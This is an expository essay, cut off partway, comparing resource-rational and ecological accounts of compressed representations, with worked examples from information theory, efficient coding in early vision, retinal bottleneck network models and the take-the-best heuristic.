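# Resource rationality and ecological rationality as explanations of efficient, compressed representations

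## What the two accounts say, and how compression is measured

Resource rationality and ecological rationality are cognitive science accounts of why minds work the way they do. On the resource-rational account, a mental process is rational if it makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation in its environment. On the ecological account, it is rational if it suits the structure of its environment. In both accounts, the environment is the distribution of problems and inputs that a learner meets. For a person, this is roughly the situations they repeatedly face. For an artificial neural network, it is the training data and objective.

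Researchers have used both accounts to explain representations, the internal states that stand for something and that a system uses to predict, decide or act. The idea is that a learner with limited capacity, in a world full of patterns, should form a compact description that keeps what matters and drops the rest. Compression here means describing something with fewer bits, possibly with some loss of detail. An abstraction is a representation that treats different things as the same because the difference doesn't matter for its use. For example, a driver uses an abstraction when they treat every shade of red traffic light as "stop". Whether either account implies compact representations depends on which resource is scarce.

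### From Simon to rational analysis

Both accounts go back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who objected in the 1950s to the "economic man" of textbook theory. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes this figure as someone with thorough knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and enough skill in calculation to find the best option open to him every time. Simon thought that real people save effort by going through their options only until they find one that is good enough, a strategy he named satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 from one of seven gambles. She may take the second because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75, and never look at the remaining five.

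How well satisficing works depends as much on the available gambles as on the person choosing. The search is short and takes little effort when good options are common, but a selective chooser can search for a very long time when they are rare. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory, though people tend to remember the theory for its claims about mental limits. Simon's example was an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is crooked mostly because the beach is uneven, and another small creature with its home in the same place might well follow a very similar path.

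Simon was also willing, for the purposes of theory, to treat limits on the decider's own memory and speed of thought as further facts about the problem, writing that the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". In later work he separated substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it achieves the actor's goals under the given conditions, so once the goals are fixed, it depends only on the environment. Procedural rationality concerns the deliberation itself, which depends on what the actor is able to compute.

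In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson took up the substantive half as rational analysis, which explains behaviour by working out the optimal solution to the problem a learner faces in its environment. The researcher specifies the goals of a cognitive system, builds a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted, and makes as few assumptions as possible about computational limits. The researcher then derives the optimal behaviour, compares it with published experiments, and starts again if the predictions are wrong. The method is attractive because countless mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and most of them can be ruled out by requiring that a mechanism solve a sensible problem well.

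Anderson's treatment of categories, which Icard (2023) works through in *Resource Rationality*, shows both the strength of the method and its difficulties. Anderson supposed that people form categories to make predictions. For example, someone meets a new animal, sees some of its features and wants to guess one she can't see. The ideal solution is to consider every possible way of sorting all the objects she has met into groups, work out what each sorting implies about the hidden feature, and average the answers, weighting each by the probability of its sorting. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten objects and about 52 trillion ways to sort twenty. Anderson could not compute this ideal, so he had the model keep only the most probable grouping after each new object and build on it.

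Much of the explanation turned out to come from the shortcut. People's categories depend on the order in which they see the examples, an effect that the shortcut produces and the ideal calculation never would. Anderson had worried that computational limits might be the "Achilles' heel" of his approach. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) drew a more constructive lesson, which was to keep the ideal and the limits separate so that researchers can compare people with the ideal and also try different shortcuts. Later researchers tried one that keeps a random sample of groupings instead of the single best, and it fitted the data better still.

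### Ecological rationality

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their collaborators drew a different lesson from Simon. They study heuristics, simple rules for judging or deciding that ignore part of the available information, and ask which rules succeed in which environments. A rule that uses only the most valid cue does well where one cue outweighs the others, while counting the cues for and against does well where the cues are about equally good. We can't tell which of these rules is rational without knowing how the cues behave in the environment.

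There is a general mathematical reason for this. *The roots of rationality* (Bhui, Dorst and colleagues) connects ecological rationality with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning or optimisation algorithm is best across all possible settings. Every learner relies on assumptions, and every assumption is misleading in some environment. So a claim that a rule is good is incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

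An ecological explanation of a behaviour therefore describes both the rule, precisely enough to run on a computer, and the environment: how many cues there are, how reliable each one is, how much they overlap, and how much experience the decider has. The researcher then checks whether the rule does well under those conditions, ideally against more elaborate rules. The researcher doesn't need to find the best possible rule.

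### The resource-rational objective

Bounded optimality, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked out in 1995 for artificial agents, means finding the program that does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. Icard retells their example of a mail-sorting machine. The designer has several neural networks that read handwritten postcodes, and the more accurate ones may take longer. If the machine is still reading when the next parcel arrives, it jams. The best program depends on the timing of the parcels, even when the networks stay the same. With a fixed time limit, it runs the most accurate network that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain and parcels tend to come quickly, it's better to run several fast networks in order of increasing quality, so that some answer is ready whenever the next parcel arrives.

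Resource-rational analysis applies the same standard to people. In Icard's notation, for a program $\pi$ from the set $\Pi$ of programs that the agent could run,

$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi),$$

where $U$ is how well the program does at the task on average over the environment and $C$ is what running it costs on average. The resource-rational program is the one with the highest $V$. Lieder and Griffiths write out a version for a single decision:

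$$h^{*} = \underset{h \in H_B}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid h, E\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h, E\big].$$

Here $H_B$ is the set of heuristics the brain $B$ can carry out, and $E$ is the environment. The cost depends on the time $t_h$ the heuristic takes, the mental resources $\rho$ it uses, and $\lambda$, the value of what else the person could have done with those resources in that time.

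Nobody has direct access to $E$, so Lieder and Griffiths average once more, over all the environments that fit the information a person has from experience and evolutionary history. On their view, evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this equation already, and people use the resulting rule rather than solving the equation in their heads.

The cost term is the part most open to doubt, because a theorist could make almost anything look optimal by choosing the right costs. Theorists rarely know the true cost of a mental operation, so they count something else, such as seconds or retrievals from memory, and convert it to a cost using a factor fitted to data. Icard points out that this factor has to be the same for every program in the set, which leaves much less room to tailor the costs to a desired result than one might fear. Theorists are still free to choose what to count,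 though, and much of what follows depends on that choice.

### The steps, with an example

Griffiths and colleagues laid out resource-rational analysis in four steps, and the 2020 paper by Lieder and Griffiths splits the last step in two. Both papers illustrate the method with an analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, which starts from a well-known finding. When people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random, they usually pick each option about as often as it pays off instead of settling on the better one. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it looks like a mistake.

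The analysis begins with the function, meaning the problem and its ideal solution. Here the problem is to collect rewards, and the ideal solution is to choose the better option every time. The second step is to model mental computation as a set of elementary operations and the resources each one uses. Vul and colleagues assumed that the mind can't read probabilities directly but can imagine outcomes, drawing one sample at a time from its beliefs about whether an action will be rewarded, and that each sample takes time. The third step is to find the best algorithm under those assumptions, which here means the number of samples per decision that yields the most reward per unit of time. They found that this number is very small, and that one sample is best if carrying out the action takes at most three times as long as imagining it. A person who decides from one sample is probability matching.

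For example, suppose one option is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. Always choosing the better one succeeds 70% of the time. Going by one sample succeeds 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and going by the majority of three samples succeeds about 61% of the time. If acting takes three times as long as drawing one sample, the one-sample chooser averages 0.58 rewards in four units of time and the three-sample chooser averages 0.61 in six, so the one-sample chooser has a much higher reward rate. If acting takes a hundred times as long, the three-sample chooser's rate is slightly higher.

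The fourth step is to compare the predictions with behaviour. The optimal number of samples rises with the stakes, and people's behaviour changes in the predicted direction, from matching towards always choosing the better option as the money increases. This is a fairly weak test, since plenty of theories predict that people try harder for more money. Finally, the researcher either refines the assumptions and repeats the process, or stops. Lieder and Griffiths allow stopping when the assumed constraints are realistic enough, even if human performance still falls well short of the prediction. Griffiths and colleagues remark that Anderson's scheme had no stopping rule.

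People sometimes fall short of the optimum in these comparisons. When participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence before answering than would maximise their reward. In planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people reached about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, but their individual planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. So "resource-rational" describes people approximately at best, and how closely it fits depends on the task.

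### Where the accounts agree and where they part

In both accounts, a strategy can be judged rational or irrational only relative to an environment. The averages in the resource-rational objective depend on the environment $E$, so a different $E$ generally means a different best heuristic. In the ecological account, rationality is a relation between a rule and an environment.

The two accounts differ in how they use a description of the environment. The resource-rational theorist specifies a set of possible mechanisms and the resources each one uses, then solves for the best one. The ecological theorist starts with rules that people plausibly use and maps out where each one succeeds, often while doubting that minds optimise anything (a disagreement that the take-the-best heuristic makes explicit). Icard regards the difference as largely one of emphasis. He suggests that saying a simple heuristic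 beats an elaborate method in some environment amounts to saying that the heuristic has a higher $V$ there.

This seems right as far as scoring goes. But while a researcher needs only two scores to show that one rule beats another, showing that a rule is the best available requires knowing every rival rule and the resources each one uses, and for most real tasks nobody knows either.

The two styles can also lead to the same result, as when a full optimisation produced a heuristic that an ecological theorist could have proposed. One group used a computer to derive the best strategy for choosing among several bets when a person has to click to reveal each payoff. For low stakes, with one outcome much more probable than the others, the program found a rule that no one had described before. A person using it checks only what each bet pays under the most probable outcome and takes the first bet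 whose payoff is high enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule on just the sort of problem where it is optimal.

### Bits, rate and distortion

To say that one representation is more compact than another, one needs a unit. The usual choice is the bit, and the theory comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s. Suppose someone has to report a long series of outcomes in strings of 0s and 1s. Common outcomes should get short strings and rare ones longer strings. The best code spends about $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome of probability $p$, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy,

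$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

Icard's example has eight outcomes. If all are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits and the best code gives each outcome its own string of three binary digits. If one outcome has probability 1/2, two have 1/8, three have 1/16 and two have 1/32, the best code uses strings of one to five digits and averages about 2.3 bits.

When the code that fits the lopsided world is used where all eight outcomes are equally likely, it averages about 3.6 bits. That is worse than the plain three-digit code, which doesn't rely on some outcomes being more likely than others. A compressed code is literally an adaptation to a particular environment, and it can be less efficient than an uncompressed code in an environment it doesn't fit.

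Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another. For an input $X$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(X;R) = H(X) - H(X \mid R),$$

the uncertainty about the input beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who can see the representation. It's symmetric, so $R$ tells as much about $X$ as $X$ does about $R$. The rate of a representation is the mutual information between it and its input, i.e. the bits it keeps. The distortion is the average cost of the errors it causes. Rate-distortion theory, also Shannon's, connects the two by asking for the lowest rate that keeps the distortion at or below some limit $D$:

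$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X}),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed input and $d(x,\hat{x})$ is the cost of taking $x$ for $\hat{x}$.

In the simplest example, reporting fair coin flips perfectly takes 1 bit per flip. If 11% of the reports may be wrong, a listener is still unsure whether a given report is correct. That uncertainty is the entropy of a coin that lands one way 11% of the time, which is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17 ≈ 0.5 bit. The report reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.5, so it must carry at least 0.5 bit. In general, $R(D) = 1 - H_b(D)$ for error rates $D$ up to one half, where $H_b(D)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands one way with probability $D$.

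Reaching that limit takes ingenuity. The obvious way to use half a bit per flip is to record every other flip and guess the rest, which gets a quarter of the reports wrong. A better method is to group the flips in threes and record only which side came up more often in each group. Of the eight possible triples, two are reported perfectly and six with one mistake, so the error rate is again 25%, but this method uses only a third of a bit per flip.

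| Way of reporting fair coin flips | Bits per flip | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Record every flip | 1 | 0% |
| Record every other flip, guess the rest | 0.5 | 25% |
| Record the majority of each three | 0.33 | 25% |
| Theoretical limit at 25% errors | 0.19 | 25% |
| Theoretical limit at 11% errors | 0.5 | 11% |

Longer blocks do better. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of 1,000 flips, and roughly $2^{500}$ of them lie within 110 changes of any given sequence. A list of somewhat more than $2^{500}$ well-spread sequences therefore contains a close neighbour of nearly every actual sequence. The sender identifies that neighbour, which takes a little over 500 bits.

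The relationship between bits and errors is nonlinear. Tolerating 1% errors saves only about 8% of the bits, while tolerating 11% saves half. The best code also depends on how bad each error is. As Lieder and Griffiths observe, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than confusing two edible ones, and a sensible distortion measure gives the first error more weight. The best code then uses its bits to separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and can represent differences among the edible ones imprecisely. It uses no bits for distinctions that never affect any outcome.

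The same mathematics applies to actions. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, consider an agent that sees the state of the world $x$, picks an action $a$ and pays for the mutual information between the two. It maximises

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}[v(a,x)] - I(a;x),$$

where $v$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how much reward counts against information. With two equally likely states and a different right action in each, this is the coin problem in another guise: an agent that spends half a bit per decision can act correctly 89% of the time. The solution in the general case is

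$$p^*(a \mid x) \propto p^*(a)\, e^{\beta v(a,x)},$$

where $p^*(a)$ is how often the agent takes the action overall. When $\beta$ is high the agent nearly always does the best thing for the state it's in. When $\beta$ is low it repeats whatever it usually does and mostly ignores the state, which looks a lot like habit.

### The information bottleneck and description length

Rate-distortion theory needs a distortion measure, and often nobody knows what the right one is. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a way round this, the information bottleneck, which compresses an input while keeping what it tells about a chosen second variable. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the variable of interest and $T$ the compressed representation, the method looks for the $T$ that minimises

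$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $T$ can depend on $Y$ only by way of $X$. The term on the left is the price of what $T$ keeps about the input, the term on the right rewards what $T$ tells about $Y$, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate.

The roll of a die has an entropy of about 2.6 bits. For a gambler who has bet on odd or even, a representation that records only odd or even takes 1 bit and keeps everything relevant to the bet. (The bit is worth keeping when $\beta$ is above 1; below that, the best $T$ carries no information.) For a gambler who has bet on high or low, the best representation also takes 1 bit, but it groups the numbers differently. The abstraction that the method produces therefore depends entirely on $Y$, which someone has to choose. For a brain or a neural network, that choice is a hypothesis about what the system is for.

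Mutual information is a property of probabilities, and it leaves something out. The list of $2^{500}$ sequences in the coin example has to exist somewhere, and the rate doesn't include a single bit for storing it. Description length does count such things. In the version that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises

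$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}),$$

the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data with the model's help. For example, let a coin come up heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. Under the assumption of a fair coin the record takes 1,000 bits. Under the assumption of a 90% bias it takes about 469, plus roughly 5 to state the bias, so the biased model wins by a wide margin. With six heads in ten flips, a 60% bias would save about 0.3 bits on the data and cost more than 1.5 to state. There the shorter description is the one that calls the coin fair.

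The second case favours simplicity even without limits on cognitive capacity. With only ten flips, a learner with unlimited memory should still prefer the cruder model. Bhui and colleagues make a similar point from statistical learning theory. They argue that limited data alone are a reason to compress, because a learner has to compress its data to generalise beyond them. They mention machine-learning systems that enforce this by passing the data through a narrow layer of a neural network.

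### Three kinds of economy

"Efficient" can mean at least three things: using fewer bits, using fewer active units (or less energy), and doing less computation. Researchers often switch between these meanings, although using less of one resource can require more of another. Icard similarly sorts the resource demands in this literature into informational, metabolic and computational ones.

Two codes can carry the same number of bits but use different amounts of energy. Eight on/off units can label 256 equally likely objects, with four units active on average. A bank of 256 units, with one unit reserved for each object, can label them too. Both codes carry 8 bits, but the bank needs 32 times as many units and has only a quarter as many active at any moment. Which code is more efficient depends on whether having more units or keeping more of them active takes more resources. Activity in the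 brain takes so much energy that, by one estimate Lieder and Griffiths cite, only about 1% of neurons can sustain substantial activity at once. If so, the larger bank may be the more efficient code.

Saving bits can also require more computation. The half-a-bit code for coin flips compresses very well, but using it naively is infeasible because the sender has to find the nearest neighbour on a list with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Structured codes reduce the computation but don't eliminate it. Conversely, people can save computation by storing more. Someone who has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 and remembers it is storing a redundant fact, since it follows from things she already knew, but she is better off for it if the question keeps coming up. Lieder and Griffiths describe evidence that people do this in reasoning, memorising a hypothesis once they have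 come up with it and retrieving it later for related questions.

For these reasons an efficient representation need not be a compressed one. Redundancy can also protect against noise. If a unit gives the wrong signal 10% of the time, taking the majority vote of three independent copies reduces the error rate to 2.8%, so redundancy may be efficient in a system made of unreliable parts. Redundancy can also help with multitasking. Icard discusses a neural pathway used for recognising both words and colours. Sharing the pathway makes learning faster and more effective, but the two tasks interfere with each other. Separate pathways duplicate some machinery but let both tasks run at once. Which arrangement is more efficient depends on how often the tasks coincide.

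### What follows for representations

On the resource-rational account, a mind should keep a distinction if the benefit of acting on it outweighs the resources needed to keep it. When those resources are measured in bits, the account predicts compact representations and some details of their shape. Bhui and colleagues consider a mind that must register value with a limited number of internal states. The mapping from values to states that preserves the most information approaches the cumulative distribution of values in the environment. Roughly, the mind stores a price as its rank among the prices it has met. It therefore discriminates finely where most prices fall and poorly at the extremes, and its sensitivity should shift when the prices around it change. Experiments on choice show both effects. People are less sensitive to a given difference in value when the values are far from the usual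 range, and also when the options on offer vary widely.

When the learner has to save computation, we should instead expect it to tend to ignore some variables. In one analysis of causal reasoning that Lieder and Griffiths review, the best policy was often to consider only the one to three variables most relevant to the question. When the learner has to save energy, we should expect a code with few active units, though it may have a great many units in total. So the claim that a learner uses its resources well doesn't predict anything definite about a representation unless we specify the resource, preferably one that somebody has measured independently of the behaviour we want to explain.

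The ecological account explains compact representations by the simplicity of the decision rule, without appealing to a budget. A person who decides by one good cue needs to represent that cue and perhaps little else. The account predicts that the content of the representation will depend on the environment. Where a different cue is the valid one, the mind should retain that cue instead, and where every cue adds information, it should retain more of them.

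The two accounts differ most clearly when memory and computation are plentiful. The basic resource-rational objective then gives no reason to discard any detail that might be useful. The ecological account can still give one, because in some environments extra detail misleads a learner with limited experience. Lieder and Griffiths' more careful objective, which averages over the environments a learner might be in, can account for part of this, so it also predicts that a learner with ample resources will ignore some information. How much the learner ignores depends on how much experience it has had, which an experimenter can vary.

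## Early vision: a code fitted to natural images

Researchers first worked out in detail how a representation might suit the statistics of its environment by studying vision. In a natural scene, neighbouring points are usually about equally bright, because they tend to belong to the same leaf or patch of sky. As *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* notes, this leaves extensive areas of nearly uniform light. If the eye signalled the brightness of every point separately, most of its signals would carry information the brain could have guessed from the neighbouring points.

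For example, suppose each point in a row is light or dark equally often and matches the point before it 90% of the time. Reporting 1,000 points separately takes 1,000 bits. But someone who knows one point has only about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next, so a code that uses this correlation needs about 470 bits and loses no information.

The psychologist Fred Attneave illustrated the redundancy of images in 1954 with a guessing game in which a person predicts a picture one small square at a time. The guesses are nearly always right inside a uniform area, and most mistakes occur at edges and corners, so the information is concentrated there. The physiologist Horace Barlow applied this idea to nerve cells in papers of 1959 and 1961. His efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory systems encode their natural stimuli efficiently, partly by removing such redundancy. *Context dependent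 adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) notes that these systems therefore have to be responsive to the distribution of those stimuli.

The retina seems to do some of this. Its output cells, the ganglion cells, send signals to the brain through the optic nerve. Each responds to light in a small region, its receptive field, and in many of these fields the centre and surround have opposite effects. An ON cell fires when a small spot is brighter than the ring around it, and an OFF cell fires when the spot is darker. Neither responds much to uniform light, so they mostly signal where the light changes.

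### The fly's response curve

In *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, Laughlin (1981) tested the hypothesis on the large monopolar cell in the fly's eye. This cell gets its input from six photoreceptors that receive light from the same point, and it responds with a graded change in voltage. The voltage has a limited range and some noise, so the cell has only a limited number of distinguishable levels, and the code must assign contrasts to them.

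Let $s$ be the contrast, $p(s)$ its distribution in the fly's surroundings, and $r = f(s)$ the cell's response, which rises from 0 to 1. Where the curve $f$ is steep, it spreads a narrow band of contrasts over many levels, so each of those levels comes up less often:

$$p(r) = \frac{p(s)}{f'(s)}.$$

If the noise is the same everywhere on the scale, the response carries the most information when all levels come up equally often, since that is when their entropy is highest. Equal use means $p(r) = 1$, so $f'(s) = p(s)$, and therefore

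$$f(s) = \int_{-\infty}^{s} p(s')\,ds'.$$

This is the cumulative distribution, so the cell in effect reports each contrast by its rank, as in the earlier example of prices.

For example, a cell might have eight response levels and receive contrasts that follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the levels evenly divide the range within four standard deviations of the mean, 68% of contrasts fall in the middle two levels and the response carries about 2.1 bits. With the cumulative curve, each level covers an eighth of the contrasts and the response carries 3 bits.

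Laughlin measured contrasts in the fly's natural surroundings, computed their cumulative distribution, and found that it closely matched the responses he recorded from the cell. This is unusually good evidence because he measured the environment independently of the cell and had no cost factor that he could adjust to make the prediction fit.

The derivation assumes that every distinction is equally worth making. Bhui and colleagues mention that the same curve also minimises mistakes in ranking two values drawn from the environment, a reasonable goal for an animal that mostly needs to know which of two things is brighter. A different curve would suit an animal better if one rare contrast meant a predator. The curve also describes only part of what the cell does. According to *Mechanisms for Neural Signal Enhancement*, large monopolar cells cancel part of the incoming signal and amplify the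 remainder, which carries the useful detail.

### Sparse coding, which saves activity

Bruno Olshausen and David Field took on whole patches of images in 1996. They wanted to explain the simple cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), each of which responds to an edge or bar of a particular orientation in a particular place. Their model rebuilds a patch $I(x)$ by adding up patterns $\phi_i(x)$, each multiplied by the activity $a_i$ of one unit. It minimises

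$$E = \sum_x \Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. (The absolute value is one of several penalties that they tried.) For each patch, the model finds the activities that minimise $E$ with the patterns held fixed, then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. It repeats both steps over many thousands of patches. The patterns must keep a fixed size, since otherwise the model could shrink the penalty by making the patterns larger and the activities smaller.

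The patterns start out random. After training on natural images, they look like small edges and bars at various positions, orientations and scales, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The objective doesn't specify edges, but they emerge because a few edges usually account for most of what is in an image patch.

Such a code can have more units than the image has pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels, and only four kinds of image occur, equally often: light in the first pixel alone, light in the second alone, equal light in both, and light in one with equal darkness in the other. A code with one unit per pixel uses one active unit for each of the first two kinds and two for each of the others, an average of 1.5. A code with one unit for each kind of image always uses one. Both codes reconstruct every image perfectly. The second has twice as many units, but on average a third fewer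 are active. Its average penalty is also lower. For an image with a value of 1 in both pixels, the activities add up to 1.41 in the second code, compared with 2 in the first.

Sparse coding therefore reduces activity rather than the number of dimensions, which it can increase (superposition, discussed in a later section, arises when a network has too few dimensions). This fits V1, which has over a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres. It fits Barlow's original hypothesis less well, and he wrote in 2001 that he had put too much emphasis on compression and on keeping the number of neurons small.

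Edge-like filters can emerge from a code that saves dimensions rather than activity, so finding them does not show that activity is the scarce resource. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) had each layer of a deep network compress its input onto the main ways natural images vary, without labels or a task. The features progressed from edges and colours to textures and shapes, and they predicted responses in human visual cortex measured with brain scans.

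Selective receptive fields may improve performance as well as save resources. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, trained networks to recognise spoken digits from the output of a model ear. Networks whose units each received a band of neighbouring frequencies did better than networks whose units received the same number of randomly chosen inputs. Scrambling the order of the frequencies removed the advantage. Units that received every frequency did worse than the banded ones and overfitted more. Penalising their connection weights made them select rough frequency bands and recovered part of the difference. The structure therefore helped because it fitted the task, and a general pressure to economise produced only some of that structure. With more complex units the advantage shrank, and on the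 digits it disappeared.

### A model retina with a narrow output

If the retina and V1 both have efficient codes, the difference between their receptive fields needs explaining. Vincent and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the retina limits its connections and the cortex limits its firing, which leaves open why they limit different things. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) looked for a single explanation in the optic nerve, which has room for a limited number of fibres.

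In one study, a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, learned to sort greyscale photographs into ten categories such as horse, frog and truck. Two layers stood for the retina and the later ones for the brain. Each channel in a layer was one filter applied across the whole image, roughly like one type of ganglion cell. When the retina's output layer had 32 channels, as many as the layers around it, its filters were mostly oriented. Reducing it to four, two or one channels made its filters centre-surround, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer, which corresponds to V1. Centre-surround filters also emerged when each unit could have its own filter, and the units then fell into ON and OFF groups.

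The output was narrow only in comparison with the layers around it. A channel has about one value per pixel, so a one-channel output has as many values as the image, and a four-channel output has four times as many. The "bottleneck" prevented the expansion to 32 values per pixel.

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the model brain. With a deep brain and a single output channel, the retina was close to linear and preserved most of the image. With a shallow brain, it discarded more of the image but made the categories easier to tell apart. This fits the resource-rational account, in which what an early stage should keep depends on how much computation the later stages can do. Lindsey and colleagues therefore predicted that the retinas of small-brained animals should detect specific features, while those of primates should mostly pass the image on. The most common ganglion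 cell in the mouse does seem to detect predators overhead, and about half of primate ganglion cells are nearly linear, but both kinds of cell occur in both kinds of animal. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, have since found two nonlinear mechanisms early in the primate retina that contribute significantly to its responses to natural stimuli, so describing the primate retina as mostly linear needs some qualification.

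Later work on the filters has produced mixed results. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) notes that the original study identified its filters mainly by eye. Using an automatic classification and colour images, it found that cell types tended to separate by depth in networks with a bottleneck but not in networks without one, which supports the main observation.

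Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, dispute the explanation. In backpropagation, the usual training method, the error signal used to adjust each layer travels backwards through the same connections that carry the image forwards, so a narrow layer restricts both. Hanut and Kadmon tested the two restrictions separately. When they kept every layer wide and restricted only the error signal, the retina's filters became centre-surround. When they kept the narrow output but sent the retina an unrestricted error signal by another route, the filters were oriented.

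If centre-surround filters were the best way to send images through a narrow channel, the second network should have learned them too, provided it learned the task equally well. The result comes from one small model, but it seriously weakens the case that a shortage of fibres explains the filters. It also makes the network a worse model of the retina because, as Hanut and Kadmon point out, there is no evidence that error signals travel from the brain to the eye.

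### Encoding the present or predicting the future

Most models of efficient coding are optimized to preserve the current image. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, trained model retinas on natural movies to reconstruct either the present frame or a slightly later one, with a penalty on the energy that connections use. They then used the models to predict recordings from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders. The predictive version fitted all five datasets better, and the fit was best when it predicted 56 to 128 milliseconds ahead. About 16% of its units responded when a flash was missing from a regular series, as some real ganglion cells do. This response was almost absent in the version that encoded the present frame.

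Prediction is still a form of compression, because information that doesn't help predict the upcoming scene can be discarded. In information bottleneck terms, the upcoming scene is the variable of interest $Y$. The energy penalty also mattered, because the receptive fields became broad and indistinct without it.

The comparison is perhaps unfair to compression of the present. Taylor and colleagues' encoding model lacked units like parasol cells, a large and fast-responding type of primate ganglion cell. But *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, by Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues, had already obtained properties of parasol cells by encoding natural movies under a limit on firing. Some earlier compression models also reproduced the even tiling of receptive fields across the retina better than the predictive model does. Taylor and colleagues suggest trying an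 objective that combines compression and prediction.

### Over what span of time a code fits

An efficient code matches the distribution of its inputs, but that distribution depends on the period over which it is measured. Evolution might fit a code to the scenes a species has always lived among, or development might fit it to what one animal has seen. Cells also adjust within seconds. Laughlin compared his cell's responses with the fly's surroundings in general, which is appropriate for a fairly stable response curve. Recordings from a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly show a much less stable curve. It stretches when the speeds in the stimulus vary more widely, so that the same range of responses covers them.

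Fast adjustment makes a cell's response ambiguous. Once the cell has adapted to a dim room, the same response stands for a different amount of light, and later stages can't recover the absolute level without information about the context. Fast adjustment also makes the theory harder to test, because someone who picks the period after seeing the code will nearly always find some stretch of experience that the code fits. In a fair test, researchers specify the period in advance, change the statistics over that period alone, and check whether the code changes to match.

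The bottleneck network shows how much the period over which a code is fitted can matter. Lindsey and colleagues used training as a stand-in for natural selection, so the training method shouldn't matter much as long as it finds a good solution. But Hanut and Kadmon found that the filters depended on the route the error signal took during training, which has no obvious counterpart in evolution.

A single task is at the short end of the range. In *Beyond Suboptimality*, Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025) studied what people retain when they make a decision about what they have just seen, a much later stage of processing than the retina. Participants saw 49 circles in four colours for half a second, then picked the most common colour from either all four or only two of them. In an earlier version of the task, by Yeon and Rahnev, the most common colour was always among the options, and people seemed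 to retain only that one. Lee and colleagues suspected that this was because the task required no more.

Three experiments with 30 students each compared three models, in which people retain one colour, two colours or all four. The first experiment added trials without the most common colour, and no model fitted clearly better than the others. The second used 20, 17, 9 and 3 circles of the four colours, so knowing the two most common colours was nearly always enough, and the two-colour model fitted best overall. In the third, half of the trials tested the two rarest colours, and the four-colour model fitted best by a very wide margin.

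This is good evidence that people can retain the full set when they need it. The evidence that they retain less when that is enough for the task comes mainly from the second experiment, because the first couldn't distinguish between the models. Lee and colleagues also changed the mix of colours between experiments, partly to make the models easier to tell apart.

The second experiment also hints, though the groups were small, that people fit their representation to the trials they have seen so far and are slow to change it when the task changes. Some participants began with a phase in which the most common colour was always an option, then moved to a harder phase in which it often wasn't. In that later phase, the two-colour model still described them better than the four-colour model. For participants who started with the harder phase, the two models fitted about equally well.

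## Take-the-best: a decision rule that ignores most of the evidence

In the colour experiments, how much of a scene people retained seemed to depend on what the task required. People can also leave information out later, when deciding which of several relevant facts they know to use. Take-the-best is a heuristic for choosing between two options based on a single fact. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a model of how people answer questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It became the standard example for the ecological account because, on some real data, it gave more correct answers than methods that used all the facts.

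### The rule

The facts are called cues, for example that a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it separates,

$$v = \frac{R}{R+W},$$

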